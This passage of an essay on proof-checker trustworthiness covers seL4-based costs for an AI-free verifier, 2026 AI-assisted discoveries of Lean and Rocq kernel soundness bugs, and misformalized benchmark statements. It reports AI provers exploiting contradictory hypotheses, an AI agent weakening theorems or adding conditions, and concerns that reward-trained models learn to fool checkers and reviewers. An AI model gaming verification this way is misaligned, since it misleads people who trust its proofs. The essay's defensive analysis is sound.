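Almost all this labour went into writing proofs with an existing proof checker. Klein and colleagues, who used Isabelle to verify seL4, say that anyone with reason to worry about a bug in Isabelle could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines.

The seL4 team designed, wrote and tested its kernel at a rate of about 4,000 lines of C per person-year. At that rate, a 500-line checker would take one person about six weeks, less than a hundredth of the time that went into the proof. A 5,000-line checker for Lean's logic would take 15 months. The exported proof would be far longer than the 200,000 lines people wrote, because one line can trigger thousands of small steps in Isabelle. A longer proof takes more time to check, but the checker doesn't need more rules to handle it.

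seL4's 20 person-years went into proving one operating system kernel correct, so they don't show that building a verifier by hand is infeasible. Someone who lets an AI system write the proofs needs only the checker and a statement worth proving. The seL4 specification, which people have to trust, took four months to write.

The labour grows quickly as people verify more of the system the checker runs on. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues found that the effort of writing a proof grows in proportion to its length. A proof's length, in turn, grows roughly with the square of the number of definitions in the statement, so a statement with twice as many could need four times the work. This squared relationship held for only about 50 of the 200 or so articles in a large Isabelle archive, mostly those about software. It is still a good reason to keep anything people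 have to verify by hand very small.

### A budget for three AI-free packages

The first package is a small checker with a reviewed specification. The next adds a proof that the checker is correct and a compiler built up from a few hundred bytes. The largest also includes a verified operating system kernel. The budget makes these assumptions:

- The workers already know the logic and the tools, so training costs extra.
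- They use proof assistants, libraries and computers from before AI coding tools.
- AI systems may write the proofs that the finished checker will examine, but people write every proof about the verifier itself.
- New code costs one person-year per 4,000 lines, as seL4's did. New specifications cost four months per 4,900 lines, which was seL4's rate too.
- The low figures assume that people reuse human-written work wherever it exists, and the high figures assume that they redo most of it.

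| Work | Assumptions | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Two small checkers | 300 to 1,000 lines each, by separate programmers | 0.2–0.5 |
| Review of both checkers | Two reviewers, two weeks to two months each | 0.1–0.3 |
| Specification | 1,000 to 4,900 lines | 0.1–0.3 |
| Review of the specification | Two reviewers, each taking between half and twice the writing time | 0.1–1.3 |
| Total for the small checker | | 0.5–2.4 |
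| Proof that one checker is correct | Low: adapt Candle's proof. High: as much work as CompCert | 1–6 |
| Bootstrapped compiler | Low: rebuild an existing chain and read its early stages. High: extend it to another processor | 0.3–2 |
| Proof about the checker's machine code | Low: CakeML already provides it. High: the same effort as for seL4 | 0–2 |
| Total with the verified checker | | 1.8–12.4 |
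| Operating system kernel and its proof | Low: use an old release of seL4. High: repeat the original project, tools included | 0–22.7 |
| Review of the kernel's specification | 4,900 lines, at the same rate as above | 0.3–1.3 |
| Proof about the kernel's machine code | Low: use seL4's. High: repeat it | 0–2 |
| Drivers and other supporting code | 4,000 to 12,000 lines, without proofs | 1–3 |
| Total with the operating system | | 3.1–41.4 |

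The figures for adapting Candle and for the bootstrapped compiler are guesses, since nobody appears to have published labour figures for either. The allowance for supporting code is also a guess, and could be far too low for a machine with complicated hardware. The review times are uncertain too. At seL4's rate of nearly two bugs per hundred lines, a 1,000-line checker would contain almost 20 before anyone reviewed it. Two months per reviewer is generous for that much code, but some errors in a specification can take much longer to notice.

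A group of four people could finish the small checker in a few months, and almost any university with the right experts could afford it. In the high estimate, more than half the labour goes into reviewing the specification, so any extra money should probably go there. A larger and faster checker would take more labour. Writing two 5,000-line checkers for Lean's logic would take 2.5 person-years instead of 0.5, and reviewing them would also take more work.

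The verified checker takes several times as much labour. The high estimate is for a team that redoes most of the work instead of reusing Candle's published proof. A team that reuses the proof would still have to read the definitions in the correctness theorem and learn how to rebuild the system. The low estimate includes one person-year for this.

With the operating system included, the range is very wide, mostly because a team that accepts an old release of seL4 needs no work on the kernel proof, while one that starts from nothing needs 22.7 person-years. A team with seL4's tools and experience might need only 8, which would lower the high total from 41 person-years to about 27. At the two rates implied by the seL4 papers, 41 person-years would cost between $6 million and $10 million. A government or a large AI company could easily pay that, but might struggle to find the people.

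Spending more on a bigger team also can't shorten the schedule much. The original proof took an average of five people about four years. Klein says it was too large for any one team member to keep in mind, so people on a bigger team would have to spend more of their time explaining things to one another.

The rule that people write every proof about the verifier itself is stricter than necessary for the operating system, because a small hand-written checker could check an AI-written proof about the kernel. People have recently produced proofs of this sort with AI help for xv6, a small teaching system. Using AI for the kernel proofs could save the 11 person-years that seL4's two main proofs took. People would still have to work on the mathematical model of C, which belongs to the tools and libraries and which people have to trust. They would also have to write the checker's own correctness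 proof, because the author's honesty matters there.

### What upkeep adds

Every change to verified code may require repairs to its proof. The seL4 team recorded what several changes cost:

| Change | Time to make the change | Time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
| New operation that combines existing ones | A day | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several months | 1.5–2 person-years |
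| Single-use permission to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last two rows show that the size of a change is a poor guide to how much work it takes. The reply permission added very little code, but the kernel had to create and delete it in the middle of sending a message. Until then, the kernel had allowed such operations only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on that. The team had to prove the conditions again along many new code paths, and found that some of the conditions were false.

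The proof has kept growing, from about 500,000 lines by 2015 to more than 600,000 two years later. On the mailing list, Gerwin Klein called updating the proofs significant work but thought the team could keep it up (Gerwin, 2015). He described predicting how much work a repair would take as "a bit of a black art". Anyone who wanted a verified feature that the team had not planned would have to bring funding. Most of the changes came from new features, faster code and new properties to prove, rather than from fixing bugs in the verified code, though bug fixes are usually a large part of software maintenance.

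A builder who only wants to check proofs can avoid most of this work by not adding features. A Metamath checker doesn't need to change when mathematicians invent new theories, because the rules are in the file it reads. Its maintainers might spend a few weeks a year moving it to new machines and looking into bug reports. A verified operating system takes more work even without new features, since moving it to a new processor may require new proofs about its machine code.

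Keeping skilled people available may well take more labour than the repairs. If only one person understands a proof, the project can suddenly lose the ability to repair it. Suppose the owners of the largest package employ three people who can each repair any part of it. Over ten years that comes to 30 person-years, nearly as much as building the system from scratch and about ten times the labour of assembling it from existing parts. For the small checker, two people could share the job alongside other work.

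### Who still knows how to do it

There seems to be no public count of the people who maintain today's proof checkers and their supporting tools, but the number appears to be small. Nanoda, lean4lean and GNU Mes each depend on one to four people. Later work on seL4 also involved few people. Two people verified its compiled code, and one experienced engineer proved the main optimisation correct, working part time over seven months.

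Staff turnover is a problem even during a project. The seL4 paper by Klein and colleagues has 13 authors, three of whom had changed employers by the time it appeared. Klein and colleagues also thank five former members of the verification team. The knowledge survived because the group was large enough to teach newcomers, whereas a checker with one author has no such group. Klein lists teaching newcomers among the project's lessons.

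The evidence on people learning to write formal proofs is more encouraging. Bernstein had never used a proof assistant before his first project, and the tutorials did not help him much because their authors kept digressing into logic. When he could not find a simple way to express a rearrangement of a finite list of numbers, he asked on the HOL Light mailing list, and the system's author explained one. Turnout at the workshop on the prime number theorem suggests that at least some fields have plenty of newcomers.

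Writing proofs is a different skill from writing or reviewing a kernel. A mathematician can use Lean for years without learning how it handles bound variables or rejects a dangerous definition. Few projects need a new kernel, so few people get any practice at building one. As AI systems write more Lean code, newcomers may also get less practice at finding and repairing proofs without help. Nobody appears to have measured whether this is happening.

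A shortage of experts would affect the small checker less than the other packages, because Metamath has so few rules to learn. Every few years, the checker's owners could test whether the skill survives by asking someone new to write another one from the published rules, without using AI or seeing the existing code. At seL4's rate, 300 lines would take about a month. The exercise would train a possible successor and produce another independent checker to compare with the old ones. No comparably short exercise exists for an operating system proof, which even an experienced team would expect to take 6 person-years.

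## How hand-written checkers have fared against AI bug searches

Few people can write or repair a kernel. For a long time, soundness bugs came to light slowly, at a rate of about one a year in Rocq. According to Carneiro, periodic reports of these bugs led Lean's designers to build their own kernel from simpler parts, and for years this seemed to work. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. The developers then extended the kernel for Lean 4, partly for speed, with nested inductive types, arithmetic on very large numbers and a built-in operation for taking one field out of a structure. These changes introduced some soundness bugs.

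In December 2025, Jason Rute wrote in the Lean community's chat that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks, though he thought they might do so more often. Within eight months, people using AI had found soundness bugs in the official kernels of Rocq and Lean and in two other Lean checkers.

### Stérin's search in March 2026

In March 2026, Stérin had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 search several proof checkers for a proof of False, the statement that is never true. The search took about 72 hours, and the model had tips from experts. It produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

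If each of the Rocq proofs used a different bug, Claude found as many bugs in three days as people had been finding in seven years. That means Rocq's kernel had contained many more bugs than the yearly rate suggested. It does not mean Claude was hundreds of times better at finding them, because few people had ever spent three days doing nothing but trying to break Rocq.

The comparison between Rocq and Lean is much weaker. The model received more precise tips for Rocq than for Lean, which gave it an advantage in searching Rocq. A single search that finds no bug is also poor evidence that none exists. Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug in August 2026, and Lean's test page for that bug lists version 4.28.0 among the affected kernels. New versions come out roughly once a month, so the bug was probably already there when Claude searched the official kernel in March and missed it.

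Nanoda and lean4lean, the two backup checkers, had three known holes between them, while the official kernel had none. This is awkward for anyone who relies on a second checker, but a backup with bugs is still useful as long as it doesn't share them with the official kernel. Lean4lean is a close copy of that kernel, so its bug presumably came in during the copying.

### Lean's kernel in July and August 2026

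On 22 July, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix the bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean has "opaque" declarations, whose contents the kernel doesn't use in calculations. The kernel rejected definitions and theorems that contained a variable nothing had introduced, but it didn't check opaque declarations for such variables. According to The Lean Language Reference, an attacker could exploit the bug only from a program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat.

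Three days later, Ramana Kumar published his false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. skybrian quotes Leonardo de Moura's account of how two unrelated mistakes let it through:

- When a definition nests one type inside another, Lean's kernel builds a helper type and works with that. A parameter that plays no part in the type's contents drops out of the helper type, so the kernel never checked what the author had put there.
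- nanoda did check it. But a week-old copy of nanoda had a different bug. When an expression took a field out of a structure, nanoda did not confirm that the expression named the right type of structure.

The false proof put an expression of the second kind in the place that Lean's kernel skipped. Writing the definition in ordinary Lean could not have triggered the bug, because the part of Lean that reads source code checks the argument before passing it to the kernel. De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

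It is unclear how much of a coincidence this was. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was accidental but can't rule out that the AI model he used had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggests that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models able to find them had just become available. If the model had seen the report, the case shows the risk of slow updates. An attacker can use a public bug report to get past any copy of the checker that hasn't been updated, and then needs a new bug only in the other program.

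After the quick fix for the Collatz bug, the developers kept looking for others. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists twelve kernel changes, including the two July fixes. Three of the others fixed further soundness bugs, and most of the rest added checks as a precaution. One new check covers the type named in an expression that extracts a field, and is close to the one nanoda was missing.

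Version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, fixed three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

The first involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by calculation. This test is deliberately incomplete, so it can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored expressions it had found equal in one group, so it accepted A and C as equal only if it had already compared A with B and B with C. An attacker could use this to get different results on the kernel's two passes through a definition, which caused the mismatched induction principle in Lean's test "rec-missing-ih".

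The second bug was in the kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so it must forbid extracting data from them. Otherwise, someone could extract 0 from one proof and 1 from another proof of the same proposition, and conclude that 0 equals 1. When the kernel could not determine whether an expression was a proposition, it returned "no", and the ban no longer applied. It should have rejected the expression, just as it should have stopped at the oversized 20-bit number that Carneiro came across.

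The third bug was in Lean's runtime. Every compiled Lean program counts the references to each piece of data to determine when to free the memory. A malicious input could overflow the 32-bit counter on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The kernel could then free data it was still using, which an attacker could exploit to prove False.

This makes eight soundness bugs in about a month:

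| Version with the fix | Type of error | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | No check for stray variables in opaque declarations | comparator |
| 4.32.2 | No check of an unused parameter in a nested type (the Collatz bug) | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| 4.33.0 | A flaw in how Lean handles modules | comparator |
| 4.33.0 | Failure to recognise some universe expressions that can mean "proposition" | An external checker such as nanoda |
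| 4.33.0 | Clash between an author's names and the kernel's internal names | comparator |
| 4.33.1 | Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | "No" instead of an error when the kernel could not identify a proposition | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | Overflow of a reference counter | A checker that doesn't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |

In three of these cases, comparator alone was enough because it runs the submitted code away from the kernel. In four, nanoda would have caught the false proof. In the remaining case, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), nanoda accepted the false proof, which was based on the proposition test. This case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on two checkers. Three weeks earlier, at the start of August, de Moura could still point out that nanoda had caught every mistake the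 AI-assisted search had found. Lean has no complete written specification of its logic, so people who write a new checker have to learn many details from the official kernel and may copy its mistakes too.

In this case, the bug in both checkers came from their logic, not their programming languages. An author who misunderstands what counts as a proposition will make the same mistake in C++ or Rust, even though the two languages have little in common.

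The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that the three bugs from OpenAI require deliberately constructed input, so they don't threaten people who write their own proofs. The developers have also made such attacks harder. The kernel now checks the induction principles it generates, which it used to accept unchecked, and won't compute whole numbers larger than 128 MB. Lean also requires a newer version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make the kernel accept wrong results in rare cases. The official Linux releases had been using one of those older versions.

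### The Kernel Arena

In January 2026, Breitner opened a discussion of a public contest for Lean checkers (*Lean Kernel Arena*, 2026). The contest became more important after that summer's bugs. It runs each checker on a collection of proofs and ranks it first by how many invalid proofs it accepts, then by how many valid ones it rejects, and finally by speed. A checker may decline a proof that uses a feature it does not support.

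By late November, the Lean Kernel Arena had 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 borderline cases that a checker may either accept or reject. It listed 36 checkers, in languages including Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The fastest took about a minute of estimated processor time to check mathlib, while the official kernel took 34 minutes. Twenty-seven checkers accepted none of the invalid proofs, and the other nine each accepted between one and six. One checker, metalean-fast, still accepted the proof that tests for the Collatz bug four months after Lean's developers had fixed the bug.

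The number 36 overstates the variety. Judging by their names, several entries are versions of the same program, such as tenet, which appears in C#, Haskell and Java. Some may be AI-written. Vow, for instance, is a language that Paulo Matos developed "for agentic use", and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the checker written in it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts". The same version of that checker wrongly accepted two of the invalid proofs in November. Lean4lean accepted none, but it wrongly rejected seven valid proofs, including a large one about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. Rejecting a valid proof is much less serious than accepting an invalid one, though a user who needs that result checked has to find another program.

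A perfect score shows that a checker avoids mistakes other checkers have made, but it is weak evidence that the checker is free of mistakes nobody has made public. Developers can download almost all of the tests and correct their checkers until they pass, and many of the invalid proofs come from known bugs. The official kernel also rejects all 97 invalid proofs, which it could not have done in July.

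The collection is very valuable to someone writing a checker by hand, though. Its 141 small tutorial tests go through Lean's logic one feature at a time, and its invalid proofs cover mistakes a careful author could easily make. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* targets checkers that compare the calculation rules in a proof file with themselves instead of with rules they derive independently. Any set of rules passes such a comparison, and nanoda accepted the test's false proof until its developer corrected the program. Someone building a new checker can run these tests without using AI or trusting whoever wrote them.

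### What now depends on these checkers

Bugs in proof checkers matter more now that mathematicians accept results that only a computer can check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, he published about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean reported that its checker had accepted the code, and it declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The article argues that people can cross-check such a result because a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. This is true of most of the bugs found that summer, but not of the one in the proposition test.

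In *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview in Superinteressante, de Moura mentions that the mathematician Terence Tao tells people who claim to have proved a conjecture to check it in Lean first. This is sensible advice for catching ordinary mistakes, which is what most failed proofs contain. In January, Tao (2026) warned about a problem with the statement rather than the kernel in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*. Lean had accepted an inequality that did not mean what he intended. De Moura adds that members of the Lean community checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with checkers they had built themselves. If those checkers work independently of the official kernel, this is the best protection currently available for a proof of that length.

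Two people who work on formal verification have bet $256 on whether a false proof will fool the experts. The one who expects it to happen wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and its flaw takes at least 48 hours to find. The flaw can be a software bug or a subtly wrong statement.

He mainly argues that commercial pressure pushes AI companies to train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and that models trained this way tend to find ways to cheat. He also points out that outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's models found the bugs because somebody asked them to or while trying to earn a reward. In the second case, a model could learn to fool both the kernel and the people who read its work.

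His opponent, who writes extensions for Lean, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but is betting that people will notice quickly. A false proof has to reach the kernel as a file of definitions and proofs that cannot run any code, so experts can safely load it and examine it in many ways. The Collatz proof would have failed one of the simplest tests, because writing its bad definition as ordinary Lean code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. He thinks most tricks are this easy to expose, and that a text search can find the commands needed to tamper with Lean.

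The pessimist has the better case for very long proofs. The opponent admits that a small trick hidden in millions of lines would be hard to spot, and the Riemann proof is already that long. Automated checks can narrow the search, but somebody must first suspect that the proof is wrong. A false proof of something most mathematicians already believe might attract no suspicion, unlike a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The bet also covers wrong statements, so the pessimist could win without another kernel failing.

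### Do smaller checkers need an AI search too?

Nobody appears to have published a comparable AI search of HOL Light, Isabelle or Metamath, so there is no direct evidence of how they would fare in one. Paulson refused to gloat over the Collatz case because Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own, and he conceded that somebody might find a monstrous new one the next day.

The events of 2026 may mean that no hand-written checker is safe until an AI system has tried to break it. Experts wrote Lean's kernel and nanoda, and many other experts used them, yet the bugs survived until people searched with AI. Anyone who submits a proof can use the same models to attack the checker. A builder who refuses to test with AI therefore leaves in place bugs that the AI systems submitting proofs could exploit.

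This problem may instead be limited to checkers for the larger logics. Six of the eight bugs in the table involve nested types, universes, modules, equality by calculation, or the special treatment of propositions. HOL Light's kernel and the Metamath checker contain no code for any of these features, so they cannot have bugs of this kind.

The other two bugs have counterparts in smaller systems. HOL Light's kernel must also reject stray variables in definitions. Suppose it accepted the definition c = x, where x is a variable that nothing has introduced. The rule INST allows any expression in place of x, so a user could prove both c = 0 and c = 1, and therefore 0 = 1. A kernel's author could forget to check for this, as Lean's developers did for opaque declarations. Every checker also depends on a runtime or at least a compiler, which can have bugs however small the logic is. An AI reviewer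 also found a way to forge a formula in the tiny Python checker for elementary arithmetic.

The second reading fits the evidence better, though a small logic still leaves some places to look for bugs. An AI search would be a useful extra for a Metamath checker, which one person can reread in full, but it has become close to necessary for a checker of Lean's logic, because people could have found these bugs by reading the code and didn't.

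A hand-written checker stays AI-free after an AI searches it for bugs, as long as people write the repairs. Searching several checkers takes about three days, while writing one for Lean's logic takes months. HOL Light's kernel would be an obvious one to search next. That search would be most informative if the model received tips as precise as those for Rocq, because a failure to find bugs would then be harder to blame on the instructions.

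However, one search is not enough for a larger checker. Stérin's search found no way to prove False in Lean's official kernel, but searching five months later found eight soundness bugs, partly because it used newer models. Each new model is a reason to search again, and each bug needs a person who understands the kernel well enough to fix it. Lean's developers work on this full time and could respond within an hour. Someone who maintains a 5,000-line checker alone might receive several reports of soundness bugs in a month and would have to warn users not to rely on the checker until each fix was ready.

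## How formal definitions come to mean the wrong thing

Even a proof checker with no bugs would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, explain why no program can rule this out. A program can only compare formal objects, so before it can check that a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q, someone has to write Q in a formal language. Call this version S'. The program may be able to prove that S and S' are equivalent, but checking that S' means the same as Q is the original problem again. The process ends only when a person judges that some formal statement expresses what they had in mind. Kallel and El Louadi adapt this argument from James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that no proof about a program can establish how a physical machine will behave.

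The argument rules out a proof that a formal statement is faithful to the English text, but people can still gather useful evidence. A program can show that a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, or find a counterexample to a statement that should be true. An AI system can also compare the two texts, but people then rely on its judgement rather than a proof.

A wrong definition does more damage than a badly worded theorem. A badly worded theorem may mislead people who rely on it, but later proofs can still use it safely, because it is true as written and the kernel checks every step that depends on it. A wrong definition changes the meaning of every statement that uses it, directly or through other definitions. Suppose a library's definition of "encrypted" accidentally includes messages encrypted with an empty key, which leaves them unchanged. Every theorem that a program sends only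 encrypted messages would then allow plain text, even if the theorem itself were worded perfectly.

Heavy use exposes some wrong definitions. If a library's definition of "prime" included 1, mathematicians would fail to prove that each number has only one prime factorisation, and would look for the reason. A definition that only one project uses gets much less testing of this kind.

### Common types of misformalization

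**Contradictory hypotheses.** CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems for testing AI provers, includes one about an infinite word W that repeats every N letters and has no shorter period. An early version expressed this in two lines:

`(hW : Function.Periodic W N)`
`(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')`

The second line rules out every period smaller than N, including 0. But shifting a word by 0 letters never changes it, so 0 is always a period in Lean. No word satisfies both lines, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reproduces a proof in which an AI model exploits this. The benchmark has since been corrected.

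**Unexpected conventions.** Lean's library assigns a value to many expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. Division by zero gives 0, as does the square root of a negative number. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 - 3 = 0. A problem in FormalMath, another benchmark, asks for a proof that one set is part of another:

`{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂`
`{x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}`

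In ordinary arithmetic, the first set is 2, 5, 10 and so on, and the second contains those numbers and also 1, so the claim is true. In Lean, b² - 4b is 0 for every b from 1 to 4, so the second set starts at 5. The second set is then part of the first, and the claim is false.

**Swapped quantifiers and missing conditions.** The order of "for every" and "there exists" can change a true statement into a false one:

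`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ m : ℕ, m > n`
`∃ m : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, m > n`

The first line says that every number has a larger one. The second says that a single number is larger than all of them.

Hales's team made a subtler mistake of this kind in Flyspeck, their formal proof about stacking spheres. According to Kallel and El Louadi, a reader noticed in 2017 that the proof bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where c can differ from packing to packing. The intended statement uses the same c for all packings. The weaker version still bounds the limiting density of any single packing by π/√18, because c/r approaches zero as r grows. At least three groups had checked the verification, according to *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), but rerunning a proof cannot expose a mistake in its statement.

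A missing condition can make a hard problem trivial. One exercise asks for a proof that any group with 312 elements has a certain kind of subgroup for some prime number p. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the Lean version didn't require p to be prime, so a prover could choose p = 1 and complete the proof immediately.

**Added hypotheses.** An author can also assume the difficult part. In this extreme example, the theorem appears to settle the twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved:

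`theorem twin_primes`
`(h : ∀ n, ∃ p > n, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)) :`
`∀ n, ∃ p > n, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) := h`

Real cases are harder to spot. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent translated a textbook into Lean. The agent added a condition, `h_norm_obligation`, to one theorem. This condition limits the size of a matrix and does not appear in the book.

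**Redefined notation.** Rute's example, in which Lean displays 1 + 0 = 0 as a theorem, takes two lines:

`local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := Nat.mul`
`theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl`

Freek Wiedijk named this problem in his 2010 paper *Pollack-inconsistency*. Roughly, a proof assistant is Pollack-inconsistent if it can print a theorem that becomes a false statement when someone types the printed text back in. One can test for this by printing the theorem, entering the text into a fresh copy of Lean, and comparing the result with what the kernel checked. In a fresh copy, without the redefined notation, 1 + 0 = 0 is false. A program can do this comparison because both statements are formal, so redefined notation is much easier to catch mechanically than the other types of problem.

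### What audits have found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks, including different versions of the same benchmark. The checks covered about 10,000 problems and produced 4,833 findings. Most findings are only warnings. For example, 1,518 findings report a division where the program could not prove that the divisor is not zero. The researchers inspected 55 warnings by hand and judged 42 to be real problems.

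The program backed 398 findings with firm evidence, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. Half of these findings concern axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, which let a prover cite a claim instead of proving it. None of these totals gives an error rate, because many problems appear in several versions of a benchmark.

The researchers also corrected 20 problems with confirmed faults. Two AI provers had solved none of the original versions, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Errors like these, which make a statement impossible to prove, waste effort but mislead nobody. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous for a verifier, because somebody will prove it and the kernel will accept the proof. Another benchmark, ProofNet, contained weakened statements, and provers scored lower when the researchers tested them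 on a corrected version.

AI review helped only partly. On 92 problems chosen for their known errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors, but 70% of the errors it reported were false alarms. It did worst on statements that expressed something different from the original rather than leaving something out. Newer models may do better.

Meek and colleagues measured AI-written statements more directly in an audit of their own project, OpenMath, and two others. One AI model checked whether each Lean statement implied the English original and counted it as different if it didn't. In a second test, a model translated the Lean back into English without access to the original, and a model from another developer compared the two English versions.

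| Project | Subject | Statements in first test | Different, first test | Different, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | Numerical analysis | 95 | 42% | 40% |
| M2F | Mostly analysis | 1,864 | 25% | 26% |
| RepoProver | Algebraic combinatorics | 1,438 | 18% | 19% |

OpenMath had the highest rate even though its Lean code contained no unfinished proofs or added axioms. One theorem in the book covers matrices of any size n, but the agent proved it only for n from 1 to 7. Another entry defines three quantities, but the agent defined only one of them. The researchers suggest that OpenMath did worst because Lean's library has little numerical analysis to build on.

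These rates are probably somewhat too high. Two of the researchers regraded 20 OpenMath statements and agreed with the AI judge on 18. In both disagreements, the judge had rejected a faithful statement because it did not recognise a common Lean convention. If two in ten of all the OpenMath rejections are wrong, the rate is about a third instead of 42%. The M2F figure is weaker evidence, because all but 30 statements were compared with M2F's own English descriptions instead of the textbook.

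In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited proofs that AI developers had published for miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems. All 635 proofs from two systems passed the kernel-level audit, although eleven relied on Lean's compiler. But on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, 15.2% of the formal statements in one set matched their English versions poorly. Such a measure is a crude way to detect a swapped quantifier. Human experts in another project found a similar overall rate, but the two methods may not flag the same statements. Yang and colleagues also found that the "proofs" released for a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were only the benchmark's statements with placeholders for the proofs.

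*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) is the most detailed look at AI-written definitions. Ilin and Nugent had Claude Code formalise Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry, from a textbook proof. The agent finished about 5,000 lines in nine working days. One of the two researchers, a Lean expert, then spent a week reviewing the code and judged that the agent had designed only one of its 62 definitions well.

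Most of the other 61 were badly designed but not shown to mean the wrong thing. Some were far too narrow, and some duplicated definitions already in Lean's library. One had a name that mentioned three concepts it had nothing to do with. After the review, the agent made every specific change the expert had requested to the theorem statements, but its definitions did not noticeably improve.

None of this undermined the main theorem, because Ilin and Nugent had written its statement themselves, using only definitions already in the library. The agent's definitions appear only in the proof. They would matter much more if later authors used them in theorem statements, since readers may assume that a definition matches its misleading name.

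### Specifications that people got wrong

Experts who write specifications by hand also make mistakes. HACL\*, a cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use, contains 245,000 lines of verified F\* code. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that in nine years HACL\*'s developers twice found errors in the specifications they were verifying the code against.

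Bhargavan is chief research scientist at Cryspen, which develops a newer library called libcrux. In the same post, on 12 February 2026, he wrote that people had recently found several bugs in libcrux but none in its verified code. Symbolic Software, which had already published several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, disputed this. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* describes three errors in the formal material for ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers:

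- **Wrong rounding.** To round correctly when dividing by N, a program first adds N/2. Compression in ML-KEM divides by 3329, so adding 1664 is right. Decompression divides by a power of two, but the specification adds 1664 there too. It turns a compressed 0 into 832 when the compressed number is a single bit, whereas the standard requires 0.
- **Missing conversion.** The encryption specification adds polynomials written in two different representations without converting one of them first.
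- **False lemma.** A lemma in a correctness proof states that certain 12-bit numbers fit into one bit.

In the first two cases, the program was correct and the specification was wrong. The errors went unnoticed because Cryspen's build settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. Even so, the project's documentation listed the affected modules as verified.

Insofar as Bhargavan's post is a defence, he argues that Cryspen's guarantees apply only to verified modules, that libcrux is still a pre-release, and that the code repository records what has been proved. His claim is narrowly true if code with unchecked proofs does not count as verified. But he wrote the post before Symbolic Software published these three errors, so it does not address them. Simple arithmetic confirms the rounding error, and Symbolic Software also has the better case on the documentation.

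Symbolic Software overstates one point when it argues that even complete proofs would only have shown the program correct against the wrong specification. A correct program cannot match a wrong specification, so an honest attempt to finish the proof would have failed and probably led someone to the mistake. This safeguard works only when people write the program and the specification separately. It disappears if an AI system writes both, or changes the specification until the proof succeeds.

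Other published counts partly support Bhargavan's view that most bugs occur outside the verified code. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. By April, *The Verification Facade* (2026) had raised the count to sixteen across six projects. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, so all these counts come from the same critic.

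### Are AI errors different?

People and AI systems make the same types of error, but AI errors may more often make the proof easier. The two mistakes in the libcrux specification would have made the proof impossible. Many of the errors that Meek and colleagues describe made proofs easier, because the agent proved only part of a statement, added a condition, or covered only small cases. Ilin and Nugent saw the same thing in lemmas. Their agent would start proving x = y, then switch to "if x = 0 then y = 0" because that was all it needed. This is harmless in a lemma, but in a specification it gives people a weaker guarantee than they asked for.

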